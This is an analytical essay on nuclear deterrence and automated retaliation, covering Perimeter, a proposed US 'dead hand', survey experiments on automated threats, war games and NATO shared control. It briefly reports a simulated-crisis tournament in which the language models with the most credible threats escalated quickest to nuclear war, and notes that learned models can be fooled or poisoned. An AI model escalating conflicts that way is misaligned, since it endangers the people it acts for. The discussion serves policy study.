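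In the game above, suppose the defender spends 5 on mobilisation. Yielding now leaves it at −15 and punishing at −85, so it still yields. The spending can help only by signalling that the government cares about the territory, since one that cared little would probably not have spent the money. If the leader instead makes a promise that would reduce the defender's payoff by 75 if broken, yielding gives −85 and punishing −80, so the defender punishes. A launch machine also ensures punishment, but it does so by removing the option of yielding rather than lowering its payoff.

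Slantchev, another political scientist, objects that military moves sink costs and tie hands at the same time. A launch machine does too, because building it sinks a cost and switching it on ties the leader's hands.

Fearon concluded that leaders should generally prefer to tie their hands when they can, even though this raises the risk of war. In *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, Reiter (2025) argues that they almost never do. He says leaders value the freedom to stay out of the wrong war more than credibility, so they write loopholes into alliance treaties and avoid creating real risks of accidental war. A later chapter, *Leaders without Reason and Machines without Souls*, argues that no state has given a computer the ability to go to war without a human decision.

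Reiter accepts that some of these methods would work, and thinks leaders avoid them for that reason. The game partly supports him, since a defender that puts the chance of failure above one in eight should refuse a machine that is certain to respond, however well it would deter. But Reiter's evidence is about what governments have chosen so far, and a state that feared losing its ability to retaliate might choose differently.

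### What the argument assumes

The case for a launch machine depends on four premises:

1. The machine acts whatever the cost to its owner.
2. Nobody can override it once it is active.
3. It recognises the trigger correctly.
4. The adversary knows that it is active.

A program can easily be written to ignore the losses from retaliating, but the people who decide whether to build the machine and when to switch it on do care about them. One objection, then, is that a leader who would never retaliate might not activate a machine that will. In the game, a leader who retaliates is certain to lose 80, whereas one who activates the machine loses nothing if the challenger then stays out, so even a very reluctant leader might activate it. The objection is stronger if the machine normally stays off, because the challenger can then advance before anyone activates it, and a leader in the middle of a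 crisis may be too worried about failure to go ahead.

An override brings back the original problem, because a leader who can switch the machine off after an advance will do so, since losing 10 is better than losing 80. Without an override, nobody can correct a mistake. The Nautilus Institute's *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* describes the doomsday device in the film *Dr. Strangelove* as a design that pursues "always" at the expense of "never". A slow override would be a compromise. If switching the machine off takes an hour and an attack takes ten minutes, the leader cannot back down under attack but can correct faults in peacetime, provided somebody notices them at least an hour in advance.

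A machine that misses attacks deters less. If it recognises only half of all advances, the challenger will be deterred only if it sees at least an 18 per cent chance that the machine is active, twice the original threshold. Some triggers are also much easier to define than others. Instruments can measure the flash, shock and radiation of a nuclear explosion, but there is no such clear signal when soldiers without insignia cross a disputed border. A machine is therefore best suited to the gravest attacks, for which the threat of retaliation is already fairly believable, and worst suited to small provocations, where the threat is weak mainly because a leader would be reluctant to carry it out.

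The doomsday machine in *Dr. Strangelove* deters nobody because Moscow has not yet announced it. The adversary does not need to be certain about the machine, since a 9 per cent probability is enough in the game. A government could even bluff about having a machine and keep its freedom to yield. But adversaries know this too, and it is hard for a state to prove that a system is active without also showing how to defeat it. Schwartz and Horowitz have tested by experiment whether people find automated threats more believable.

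### Perimeter

The Soviet Union came closest to building such a machine. The journalist David Hoffman, who wrote a history of the system, told Daily Kos (2009) that it grew out of a fear of decapitation dating from the late 1970s, when NATO was preparing to put Pershing II missiles in Europe. Viktor Surikov, a senior missile engineer, said that well-informed officials also did not believe Soviet missiles and communications could survive an attack and retaliate effectively. He was interviewed for Hines, Mishulovich and Shull's (1995) *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*, a study for the Pentagon based on conversations with former Soviet officials.

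Much of the public detail comes from Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*. Blair, a former American missile-launch officer, interviewed Russians who had designed and operated the system, and US officials corroborated key points. Engadget's *Hitting the Books*, an extract from a book on AI, describes the check on communications, and Field (2019), in *Strangelove redux*, describes the officers who received authority at the end. Together they give this sequence:

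1. In a crisis, the General Staff sends a coded message to a radio bunker. The message contains part of the code that unlocks the missiles, so the bunker can now operate without further help.
2. Sensors watch for nuclear explosions.
3. If there are signs of an attack, the system tests its links to the General Staff. If the links work, it stays dormant.
4. If the links are dead, authority to launch passes to a few officers in the bunker.
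5. Rockets carrying radio transmitters instead of warheads take off and fly over the missile fields for about 30 minutes. Their signals launch the nuclear missiles directly, without any action by local crews.

The last step is the best documented. On 13 November 1984 American intelligence tracked two Soviet missiles launched 40 minutes apart. According to Blair, the first was a command rocket from the Kapustin Yar test site, which relayed a launch order to the second, a long-range missile in Kazakhstan that then flew towards Kamchatka.

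Witnesses disagree about whether sensors alone could have set off the launch. Surikov said that he and his subordinates designed such a trigger, using seismic, light and radiation sensors, and that two senior officials approved it. Marshal Akhromeev, the chief of the General Staff, then rejected it on the advice of General Korobushin, and it "was never realized". General Danilevich, an adviser on military doctrine, also said that the Soviets had looked into automatic systems and stopped because they were too dangerous and unreliable, according to *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009). But several other interviewees, including Vitalii Kataev, an adviser on the defence industry, said that the automatic trigger had entered service, for activation only in a crisis. *Dead Hand Revealed* (Rijmenants,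 2010) reports Kataev as saying that once leaders lifted a block, the sensors could launch the command rocket by themselves.

The 1984 test cannot settle this, because the General Staff started it and it demonstrated only the relay from bunker to rocket to missile. Surikov's testimony deserves some weight because a designer has little reason to invent the rejection of his own work. However, the record of his interview is based on the interviewer's notes, and he was recalling events from years earlier. Hoffman likewise reported that the Soviets planned full automation but dropped it as too risky.

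Even the role of the bunker officers is unclear. Blair wrote that a small team carried out "certain mechanical procedures" and that the rest was automatic. In Hoffman's account, the officers had a checklist of three conditions: the leadership had activated the system, contact with the leadership had been lost, and nuclear weapons had exploded. An officer with a checklist has little discretion but can still refuse. An attacker could not have relied on a refusal, so the officers provided a safeguard against error while only slightly reducing the credibility of the Soviet deterrent.

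On most accounts, Perimeter was semi-automated. It was also defensive, since it would respond only after nuclear explosions. Two Soviet insiders, Valery Yarynich and Alexander Zheleznyakov, said its purpose was to restrain Moscow. WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again* quotes their argument, from a 2009 *Wired* article, that leaders who knew retaliation was guaranteed would feel less pressure to launch early on an uncertain warning. Soviet warning was less reliable than American warning because the Soviets could not count on satellites and radars to confirm each other. If they were right about its purpose, Perimeter raised p by making retaliation after decapitation more likely, and may have lowered r by making a hasty launch less likely. That purpose would also explain the secrecy, since Perimeter could reassure Soviet leaders without Washington knowing about it, whereas it could not deter Washington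 that way.

The system still added a risk. RAND treats a false attack warning from Perimeter as one of three main routes to an accidental nuclear war with Russia. Because Perimeter must first be activated, this risk is low in peacetime and concentrated in crises, when other failures are also most likely.

### The proposal for an American "dead hand"

In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, who taught nuclear strategy to US Air Force officers, proposed that the United States consider an automated system of its own. Their article, Air University's *America Needs a Dead Hand*, begins with the shrinking time a president has to decide on a response. A hypersonic cruise missile might strike six minutes after launch, and a stealthy one might not be detected until it was too late to respond. An adversary that expected to strike before the president could respond might no longer fear retaliation.

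Lowther and McGiffin discuss three conventional remedies. The United States could build forces that survive a surprise attack, such as missiles on trucks and trains. It could adopt a policy of striking first when intelligence shows an attack is coming. Or it could station missiles close to its rivals, so that they face the same time pressure and agree to arms control. The fourth option is an AI system that would detect an attack, choose among responses the president had approved in advance for various attacks, and direct the forces.

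The proposed American system would delegate far more than Perimeter did. Perimeter waited for nuclear explosions and loss of contact with the leadership. The American system would act on its own assessment of incoming weapons, while the president might still be alive and able to give orders. It would save time by acting without the evidence that an explosion provides, so a false alarm that Perimeter would have ignored could start a war. Lowther and McGiffin concede that AI has often failed, and say that their main concern is the loss of time, whichever remedy the country chooses.

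O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, replies that the threat is not nearly so new. Russia's Avangard glider is slower over a long flight than an ordinary ballistic missile, so it gives leaders more warning, though it is harder to tell where it will land. The Poseidon nuclear torpedo can't reach inland command centres. Submarine-launched cruise missiles are a real danger to Washington, but have been for decades. O'Brien thinks Russia built these weapons mainly to get past American missile defences.

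O'Brien's other objection is that the machine may not receive reliable information. An adversary has a strong incentive to feed false data to American sensors before a war, and once fighting starts it will attack the sensors and the links between them. Lowther and McGiffin had mentioned a champion Go-playing program as an example of machine learning, but O'Brien points out that a Go program always has accurate data on where the pieces are. He prefers mobile command posts, spare communications, letters of last resort for submarine captains, and an Air Force One that can refuel in flight.

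Horowitz told Field that a secure second-strike capability makes speed less important, because the United States could retaliate even after a slow decision. Lowther and McGiffin reply that a second strike comes only after the United States has suffered a first one. But deterrence is supposed to prevent the first strike, and submarines that an attacker cannot find deter it whether they would fire after ten minutes or ten hours. The proposal is more persuasive about command than about weapons, since those submarines still need an order to fire. The alternatives O'Brien lists address this weakness without letting a computer start a war based on a radar track.

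In its 2022 nuclear policy review, the Pentagon, by contrast, promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to the president's nuclear decisions. Chris McGuire told ChinaTalk that when he suggested such a pledge at the White House a year earlier, Pentagon officials found it odd because they could not see why anyone would let AI decide.

Other states may have stronger motives to automate nuclear launch. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, expect it to appeal most to governments that doubt their forces would survive a first strike. They add that a ruler who fears a coup might automate nuclear forces so that only a few trusted people need to control them. Such a ruler would be automating as much to guard against the country's own officers as to deter an enemy.

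### Fixed rules and learned models

Perimeter was not AI in the modern sense. Reader Supported News' *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes* remarks that it "barely qualified as algorithmic". It followed a few fixed rules, like many autopilots and power plant control systems. Horowitz and colleagues explain that rule-based systems can be very reliable in predictable settings but often perform badly in situations their designers did not foresee. A machine-learning system learns patterns from examples, so it can combine many kinds of evidence that nobody could reduce to rules. However, it may learn something its designers did not intend, and an adversary may be able to fool it with specially designed inputs or by corrupting its training data.

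Each kind of system strains the premises differently:

| Premise | Fixed rules | Learned model |
|---|---|---|
| Acts whatever the cost | Yes, if the rules leave cost out | Depends on what it learned in training |
| Nobody can override it | Depends on the equipment and procedures around it | The same |
| Recognises the trigger | Good for simple physical signs, poor for surprises | Better with mixed evidence, but open to deception and hard to test |
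| Adversary knows what it will do | The owner can state the rule | The owner may be unable to predict its behaviour |

Models have improved greatly since 2019, so the poor performance that critics described then is no longer a reliable guide. But one of Horowitz's objections still applies. No country has ever suffered a nuclear missile attack, so a model for detecting one has to learn from simulations. Suppose designers set it to launch when it estimates the probability of an attack at 95 per cent or more. Even if its estimates were accurate, up to one in 20 launches could be mistakes, and the designers would have no real attacks to check the estimates against.

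This also makes a launch system that relies on a learned model poorly suited to Schelling's kind of risk-taking, which depends on choosing a chance of disaster large enough to frighten the adversary but small enough for the threatener to bear. The owner of a rule-based system can at least try to calculate that chance from the failure rates of its parts. Neither side would have a good way to know the chance with a learned model.

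## Experiments and war games on delegated threats

No government is publicly known to have used an automated launch system to coerce another, and Moscow kept Perimeter secret, so there is little historical evidence of how people would react to one. Researchers have therefore turned to surveys and war games. In the most direct test, *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) asked British citizens and Members of Parliament (MPs) how they would respond to a nuclear threat that a computer would carry out.

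### A Russian threat over Estonia

The scenario takes place in 2030. The war in Ukraine ended in 2025, Vladimir Putin still leads Russia, and Russian troops have invaded Estonia, a NATO member that Britain is bound by treaty to help. Putin announces that Russia will immediately launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign of NATO using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia.

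Respondents read one of two versions of this threat. In the human version, Putin would make the final decision, and British and American intelligence agencies confirm that he has given the order to his military. In the automated version, Putin has also announced that Russian AI will launch a weapon by itself if early-warning systems detect NATO missiles or strike aircraft. The agencies confirm that he has given the order and that the system is on.

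Unlike Perimeter, this machine protects a conquest and would answer a conventional attack with a nuclear one. A human leader's threat to do that is hard to believe, so automation could add more to its credibility.

The survey questions match the condition (p − r)L > B fairly well. Respondents estimated p, the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed Putin's red line. They also estimated the accidental part of r, the chance that Russia would use one by mistake even if NATO did not cross the line. Finally, they rated on a seven-point scale how strongly they supported or opposed Britain joining its allies in crossing it.

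### What citizens and MPs answered

Study 1 took place in September 2023 with 800 citizens, about 400 for each version. People who read about the machine put the chance of nuclear use 12.3 percentage points higher than people who read that Putin would decide, and the chance of accidental use more than 13 points higher. Twenty per cent of the machine group strongly opposed crossing the red line, compared with 10.9 per cent of the other group. Between 42 and 47 per cent of each group supported crossing it, so automation changed the strength of opposition more than the number of supporters.

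Schwartz and Horowitz had expected the automated threat to also disadvantage Russia by making Britons more supportive of military spending and of keeping their own nuclear weapons. They found no such effect compared with the human version of the threat. Their explanation is that any explicit nuclear threat alarmed people so much that automation could add little.

The wording of Study 1 may have exaggerated the contrast, because it stated outright that a computer rather than Putin would make the final decision, whereas a real system might have an override. Study 2, run in February 2024 with about 1,060 citizens, dropped that statement and its counterpart in the human version. Participants still found the automated threat more credible and more prone to accidents. They were also less willing to cross the line, but that difference was small enough to be due to chance.

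Study 3 used the softer wording with 117 MPs in October 2024. Each MP read both versions, in random order. This design gets more information from a small sample, but it also makes it easier for respondents to guess what the researchers are testing. Support for crossing the line was about nine percentage points lower under automation, or roughly ten MPs. If automation had no effect, a difference that large would occur about one time in 50.

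But the MPs did not find the machine's threat more believable than Putin's. Their average estimates for the two barely differ in *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), an earlier version of the same research.

| | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 800 citizens | About 1,060 citizens | 117 MPs |
| Effect of automation on the perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 12.3 points higher | Higher | Not significant (38.5% to 39.1%) |
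| Effect on the perceived chance of accidental use | Over 13 points higher | Higher | Not significant (26.3% to 28.2%) |
| Effect on willingness to cross the line | Lower | Not significant | About 9 points lower |

This split between citizens and MPs is unusual. Schwartz and Horowitz cite a review of 162 pairs of experiments in which elites and the public responded in the same direction more than 98 per cent of the time. They suggest that MPs may understand deterrence better than citizens do, or may trust that a government would test such a machine properly before using it, but they admit that the average MP is far from a nuclear expert.

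*Out of the Loop* includes a comparison that the published article leaves to an appendix. Before reading either nuclear threat, respondents read a vaguer warning, in which Putin told NATO not to attack his forces but did not mention nuclear weapons. In Study 1, 54 per cent supported crossing the line after the vague warning and 45 per cent after an explicit nuclear threat of either kind. The share who thought nuclear use more likely than not rose from 35 to 56 per cent. For citizens, the explicit mention of nuclear weapons seems to have mattered at least as much as who would launch them.

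Among MPs, whether explicitness or automation had the larger effect depends on the measure. On the seven-point scale, making the threat explicit increased opposition by 0.39 points, and automating it added another 0.18. The share of MPs who supported crossing the line fell by 13.3 percentage points between the vague threat and the automated one, and automation accounted for about nine of those points. Because the result changes this much with the measure, it should be treated as weak evidence on its own.

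### More compliance without a wider gap

Schwartz and Horowitz did not test their results against the condition (p − r)L > B, so the following calculation is an inference from their figures. In Study 1, automation raised p by 12.3 points and r by slightly more, so the gap between them shrank by about a point. By that condition, the automated threat should have deterred slightly less than the human one, but nearly twice as many people strongly opposed crossing the line when the threat was automated. The MPs' estimates show a similar discrepancy.

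| MPs' average estimates | Putin decides | Machine decides |
|---|---|---|
| p | 0.385 | 0.391 |
| r (accidents only) | 0.263 | 0.282 |
| p − r | 0.122 | 0.109 |
| Loss needed for the threat to deter | More than 8.2 times B | More than 9.2 times B |

Some respondents may instead have understood an accident as a separate danger, on top of Russia's response to a NATO attack. For them, crossing the line adds p(1 − r) to the danger they already face. The increase is 0.284 for Putin and 0.281 for the machine, so this reading doesn't solve the puzzle.

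One explanation Schwartz and Horowitz offer is uncertainty about the odds. An MP who puts the chance at 39 per cent may be confident of that figure, or may think the true chance could as easily be 8 per cent as 70. The model treats these as the same belief, but many people dislike gambling on unknown odds. MPs may have been less sure of their estimates for the machine, which is new and which nobody can reason with, and so preferred to back down. The problem with this explanation is that the machine's accident rate is just as unfamiliar, and an MP who backs down is still exposed to it.

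They compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which even a small chance of an infinite loss outweighs any finite loss. But if MPs thought that way, a 38.5 per cent chance of a nuclear attack ordered by Putin would already have made them back down.

In the model, risk aversion does not explain why the machine's threat was more effective. A risk-averse person gives extra weight to catastrophe, which amounts to a larger L, and a larger L makes both versions of the threat more effective. It would strengthen the machine's threat more only if the gap between p and r were wider for the machine, and it was not.

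MPs may also have thought retreat would be easier to justify at home, because they could tell voters that Britain faced an unprecedented danger. This would lower B, since part of a politician's gain from standing firm is avoiding the disgrace of giving in. If L is 100, the automated threat deters an MP whose B is below 10.9, so a fall in B from 13 to 10 would change the MP's answer. This explanation is plausible for politicians, but it does not explain Study 1, whose respondents had no voters to face.

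A better explanation may be that the citizens expected the accident risk to end if NATO backed down. Suppose the machine has a 2 per cent chance of misfiring in any week. If NATO gives way and Moscow switches the machine off after four weeks, the total risk is about 8 per cent. If NATO fights for 26 weeks with the machine on, it is about 41 per cent. Fear of accidents then becomes a reason to give in, much as with Schelling's little black box. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that fear of accidents might help a coercer in this way, but they recorded only one accident estimate from each person, so they cannot show how long people expected the danger to last.

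### How far the results extend

Schwartz and Horowitz told respondents that intelligence agencies had confirmed the machine was on. This removed the largest obstacle to such a threat, because a real government would have to guess whether it was on. If respondents had thought there was only an even chance that it was on, and that Putin would decide as usual if it was off, the 12.3-point increase in p would have fallen to about six points. Schwartz and Horowitz left out this uncertainty deliberately because they wanted to compare both threats in a strong form.

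In their later account, Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that a claim to have automated a nuclear launch would be more believable from a government that was losing a war and ready to gamble, or from an autocrat known to distrust the army. A government caught bluffing once would have more trouble convincing others the next time. They call the effects in their surveys "meaningful but modest" and advise NATO to rehearse its response to an automated threat.

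All the respondents were British, which may have skewed the results in either direction. Britain has nuclear weapons and a treaty obligation to Estonia, both of which are reasons to stand firm. On the other hand, Russia once built a semi-automated system and has suffered enormous losses in Ukraine, which may make its threats more believable than another country's. Citizens of a state without nuclear weapons, or with no ally under attack, might answer differently. The surveys date from 2023 and 2024, and people's opinions of AI's reliability may have changed since then.

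The respondents were also reacting to one threat at a single moment, and they were in no personal danger. A cabinet would have advisers and allies, would argue for several days, and could make threats of its own. Credible threats on both sides may not calm a crisis. In *AI Arms and Influence*, a 2026 tournament of simulated crises between language models, the two models with the most credible threats were among the quickest to reach nuclear war, though the behavior of models is doubtful evidence of what people would do.

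### A war game with thinking machines

Evidence on conventional forces is older and less exact. RAND ran an early war game and published the results in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). The report's lead author, Yuna Wong, describes the scenario in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020). In the scenario, China had become the dominant power in its region, the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it, and all of them had AI and autonomous weapons. The designers wanted to know whether making decisions at machine speed would cause conflicts to escalate just as fast.

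Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research organisation, published an account of the moves:

1. China declared that it would impose its will on the region. The United States used a cyberattack to cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from China's central AI planning system. This had little effect because the carrier was not very modern.
2. The United States and Japan held a large exercise around the Senkaku Islands, which China also claims, with their ships' missile defences set to full autonomy. China watched and did nothing.
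3. Following its AI's instructions, China sent a single destroyer to blockade a single Japanese port. The American players could see no point in this, and the blockade failed.
4. China began unrestricted submarine operations and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship.
5. The United States and Japan sent forces to hunt the submarines, and China shot down their uncrewed aircraft.
6. The United States and Japan sank a Chinese submarine with a crew aboard, causing the first deaths.
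7. China fired missiles at both fleets and caused casualties. The fleets withdrew out of range, and China declared victory. The American players said they would have considered attacking Chinese carriers next.

Wong said the designers had wondered beforehand whether robots might destroy each other without anyone caring. The first deaths "really raised the temperature", Wong said, and changed the game from then on.

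RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation, but the moves in the game suggest that other causes contributed. China's AI produced a blockade that its opponents could not interpret, which is a failure of signalling more than of speed. China also seems to have regarded uncrewed ships and aircraft as low-risk targets because attacking them killed nobody. The United States and Japan mostly kept humans in charge of decisions, so a human probably chose the step that caused the first deaths, in response to a series of attacks on machines.

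RAND also concluded that escalation is least likely when humans make the decisions and machines do the fighting, and most likely when machines decide and humans are exposed. Humans can stop to think, and the loss of a machine creates little pressure for revenge. In the game, the Americans and Japanese were closer to the safer arrangement and the Chinese to the more dangerous one. But China chose when to escalate, and its opponents repeatedly had to react.

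This was one game with one group of players, so it can show that such a sequence is conceivable but not that it is likely. China and its opponents differed in their aims as well as in their use of AI, and another group might have played the same forces much more cautiously. But because the players had to interpret each other's moves, the game exposed a problem that a survey could not. A later tabletop exercise explored a similar problem in the South China Sea, with large uncrewed forces on both sides. As Breaking Defense reports, remote control sharply limits what an operator can perceive even when the link is working, so someone steering a drone from a distant base might miss a warning that a ship's captain would notice.

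### Autonomy as a signal

Players in RAND's war game changed the autonomy settings of their weapons to show resolve. This was a limited way of committing themselves to follow through, since a ship set to fire automatically leaves its captain less room to back down. When the United States and Japan did this around the Senkaku Islands in the game, China did not visibly respond. A setting in a ship's software is hard to see from outside, and missile defences threaten only someone who attacks the ship.

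CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes crisis games from early 2023 that used random assignment to vary what players knew about a rival great power's use of AI. This had no observable effect on the players' strategies, which tended to combine diplomacy, economic pressure and other tools regardless. AI was much weaker then, so the same players might take a rival's AI more seriously today. Still, the result casts doubt on the idea that a state gains much credibility just from having AI in its forces.

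A state could also automate the signal and leave the decision to fight with a human leader. *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (2026), a theoretical paper, proposes that governments commit in advance, through laws or algorithms, to take costly steps that depend on their resolve to fight. The American system of alert levels already works a little like this, because rivals watch for changes in it.

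A made-up example shows why a rule might help. Suppose a government would fight in 30 per cent of crises, and an adversary holds back only if it thinks the chance of a fight is at least 50 per cent. If leaders choose freely when to mobilise, those who do not intend to fight will be tempted to mobilise too, and the adversary will learn little from mobilisation. Now suppose an algorithm orders mobilisation in every crisis where the government would fight and in three-sevenths of the others. It then orders mobilisation in 60 per cent of crises, and the government would fight in half of those. An adversary that knows the rule will therefore hold back when it sees a mobilisation, so the government deters in 60 per cent of crises while remaining free not to fight in any of them.

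The algorithm has to measure how much the government cares, and leaders who dislike the result will want to interfere with the algorithm. The adversary also has to believe that they can't. A failure would cause an unnecessary mobilisation rather than a nuclear launch, so the proposal is far less dangerous than a doomsday machine. But an adversary may still mistake an automatic mobilisation for preparations to attack and raise its estimate of r.

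### Robots as tripwires

Uncrewed forces create a different problem for credibility, because nobody dies when an enemy destroys them. Schelling's trip wires relied on the consequences of soldiers' deaths. Political Violence at a Glance's *Rethinking Reassurance* (2018) gives the example of the US Army's Berlin Brigade, whose destruction would have made it very hard for Washington to stay out of a war. A robot cannot serve as a trip wire unless the public comes to care about it for some other reason.

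RAND found that crewed systems might deter better than uncrewed ones, but also that replacing crewed systems with uncrewed ones might not look like a weaker commitment. These findings seem to conflict, but both could be true if allies and adversaries judge commitment by the whole force a country sends, while an attacker deciding whether to shoot at a particular target considers whether anyone is aboard. *Small Mobile Pieces of National Sovereignty* (2024), in the *Naval War College Review*, adds that navies and their adversaries are still working out what status uncrewed vessels have, so a government cannot be sure how a rival will interpret an attack on one.

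The political scientist Amy Zegart argues that the low cost of drones can make a threat more credible. For *Cheap fights, credible threats* she surveyed 259 foreign military officers and found that costly signals were less credible than theorists had assumed. According to I-Connect007's *Armed Drones Changing Conflict Faster Than Anticipated*, she reasons that a government can keep up a cheap campaign for longer. A government prepared to spend 100 on a war can fight for ten months at 10 a month, or for 50 months at 2 a month. An adversary that hoped to outlast a ten-month campaign may see no hope of outlasting a 50-month one.

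This argument is strongest when the drones themselves can inflict the punishment, and weaker when they are meant to signal that something worse will follow. A government will risk drones over things it hardly cares about, so its willingness to lose them over an island is little evidence of whether it would send soldiers there. Officers' survey answers are also only indirect evidence of what their governments would do.

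Replacing soldiers with robots may weaken deterrence less than Schelling's argument implies, because small garrisons may never have deterred much. *The Truth About Tripwires* (2021) argues that strategists have focused too much on credibility and too little on capability, and that troops sent to deter an attack should be able to shift the local balance of power on their own. By this standard, a thousand effective drones could deter an attack better than a hundred soldiers whose main role is to draw their country into the war if they are killed.

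The condition shows how the two effects might offset each other. Suppose that killing a small garrison would bring its government into the war with probability 0.6, while destroying robots would do so with probability 0.3. If r is 0.02 and L is 50, (p − r)L is 29 with the garrison and 14 with the robots. An invader that values the territory at 20 is deterred by the garrison but not by the robots. If the robots also make the invasion harder and reduce its expected value to 12, they deter the invader too. These figures are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones. Recent work on uncrewed forces has often concentrated on their effect in battle. The Atlantic Council's *Aquatic Tiger* (2026), for example, examines submarine drones in a war over Taiwan. In it, the American commander in the Pacific describes a form of deterrence by denial, an "unmanned hellscape" in the Taiwan Strait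 that would give other forces a month to act.

NATO now has to make this choice on its eastern border. CSIS's *Drone Substitutes* argues for defending Europe without relying on large deployments of American troops. In May 2026, Defense News' *NATO eastern deterrence strategy takes shape around autonomous zone* reported plans for an area where only uncrewed systems would operate, with linked sensors, drones and long-range weapons to find and hit invading Russian forces at the start of a war. Latvian troops tested ground robots for the plan during an exercise that month.

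Such a zone could increase an invader's losses, but it would not replace American soldiers. According to RUSI's *NATO 3.0*, US troops in Europe make it credible that Washington would join a war there and might eventually use nuclear weapons. The force need not be large to do this, and RUSI considers the cancelled deployment of advanced American conventional weapons more damaging than the fairly limited troop withdrawals so far. NATO could keep some of the benefit of both the zone and the troops by stationing American soldiers behind the robots. Even then, a Russian force that stopped inside the zone might destroy a great deal of equipment without killing any NATO soldiers, and the allies would have to decide whether that was worth a war.

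## Control split between several decision-makers

Several governments may have a say in how an alliance responds to an attack. If they share control of their weapons under a veto rule, nobody can use force unless every party agrees, which makes force less likely. Under independent control, any party can use force without asking the others, which makes force more likely.

### The arithmetic for two allies

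Suppose an adversary thinks that each of two allies has a 0.30 chance of acting after defiance and a 0.02 chance of acting without cause, and that they decide independently. Under a veto rule both must act, so

p = 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.09 and r = 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004.

Under independent control the adversary escapes only if both hold back, so

p = 1 − 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.51 and r = 1 − 0.98 × 0.98 ≈ 0.04.

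| Arrangement | p | r | p − r | (p − r)L if L = 100 | Result if B = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One party alone | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.28 | 28 | Deters |
| Veto rule | 0.09 | 0.0004 | 0.09 | 9 | Fails |
| Independent control | 0.51 | 0.04 | 0.47 | 47 | Deters |

The veto rule cuts the chance of an unprovoked attack from one in 50 to one in 2,500, but it weakens the threat so much that deterrence fails. Independent control strengthens the threat but roughly doubles the chance of an unprovoked attack.

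A veto rule sometimes does better than independent control. It multiplies the single-party gap by p + r, because p² − r² equals (p − r)(p + r), while independent control multiplies the gap by 2 − (p + r). A veto rule therefore widens the gap whenever p + r is more than 1. For example, if two reckless allies each have a p of 0.90 and an r of 0.85, either one alone has a gap of 0.05. The gap grows to about 0.09 under a veto rule and shrinks to about 0.01 under independent control, so these allies deter better if they can restrain each other.

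Real allies seldom decide independently, because they see the same attack, share intelligence and talk to each other. The next table shows the effect of increasing the correlation between their decisions from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always the same).

| Correlation | Veto rule: p | r | p − r | Independent control: p | r | p − r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.090 | 0.000 | 0.090 | 0.510 | 0.040 | 0.470 |
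| 0.5 | 0.195 | 0.010 | 0.185 | 0.405 | 0.030 | 0.375 |
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.020 | 0.280 | 0.300 | 0.020 | 0.280 |

At a correlation of 1 the allies behave like a single party, and it no longer matters which rule they use.

The allies' responses to real attacks might also be more closely correlated than their mistakes. If they always respond alike to defiance but make mistakes independently, a veto rule gives a p of 0.30 and an r of 0.0004. The gap between them is slightly wider than the 0.28 for one party alone. So a veto does little to weaken deterrence among allies that see a threat the same way, and it's a useful safeguard against mistakes if they check the evidence separately.

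### Two keys for one weapon

NATO agreed in December 1957 that the United States would store nuclear warheads in Europe and hand them over to allied forces in wartime. Michaels's *No Annihilation Without Representation* (2022), an archival history of how NATO planned to decide on nuclear use, explains that this gave each side a veto over these weapons, since Washington could refuse to release a warhead and the ally could refuse to let its forces use it.

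The Thor missiles based in Britain had two physical keys. According to doc.surf's *Nuclear sharing*, a British officer's key began the launch sequence and an American officer's key armed the warhead, but there was no real protection against the British seizing the American key. In a similar arrangement today, several allies contribute planes that can carry American bombs, and NATO's policy statement of May 2026 says the United States keeps "absolute control and custody" of the weapons.

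With a dual key, an ally could stop its own pilots from dropping an American bomb, but it couldn't stop the president from ordering a missile launch from an American submarine. The low p of a veto rule therefore applies only to the shared weapons, not to the alliance's whole deterrent.

American presidents also made limited promises about nuclear use to some host countries. Under an understanding recorded in 1961, the president and the British prime minister would decide jointly before certain forces based in Britain used American nuclear weapons. In 1983 British officials considered asking for a second key to the American cruise missiles arriving in Britain. They rejected the idea because it would imply that Britain had lost confidence in the Americans, and because Italy would then want a key too. Britain may have had an informal veto anyway, because the crews were supposed to move the missiles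 to firing areas outside their bases, which required British cooperation. However, the crews could technically fire from inside the bases.

The allies as a group never obtained a veto over nuclear use. NATO's Athens Guidelines of 1962 promised consultation before a nuclear response to ambiguous aggression and anticipated it after a large conventional attack. The allies accepted that there would be very little chance to consult after a Soviet nuclear attack. Even after consultation, the country that owned the weapons would make the final decision.

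A veto for all 15 members would have left the threat with little credibility. If each member independently had a 0.90 chance of agreeing, all 15 would agree only about 21 per cent of the time. In 1963 the strategist Klaus Knorr suggested letting five members decide by majority vote in wartime. If each had a 0.30 chance of agreeing, p would be about 0.16, which is higher than under a two-party veto but well below the figure for one government acting alone. Knorr's plan also had a political defect, since three members without nuclear weapons could have outvoted the United States and Britain, the two members that had them.

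West Germany wanted a say because it would have been the main battlefield, but vetoes could have slowed a decision and led to more destruction deep inside the country. Michaels cites West German officials who thought several fingers on the "safety catch" would make deterrence less credible.

### The Multilateral Force

In December 1960 the United States proposed a more ambitious form of sharing, a NATO nuclear force with crews from several countries, known as the Multilateral Force. Alberque (2017), in *The NPT and the Origins of NATO's Nuclear Sharing Arrangements*, explains that it was meant to give West Germany a greater voice in nuclear decisions while keeping it from building its own bomb. Time's *NATO Facts Without Flowers* describes a later version with 20 surface ships carrying Polaris missiles. Washington would keep its veto at first, and some kind of executive body would eventually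 control the fleet.

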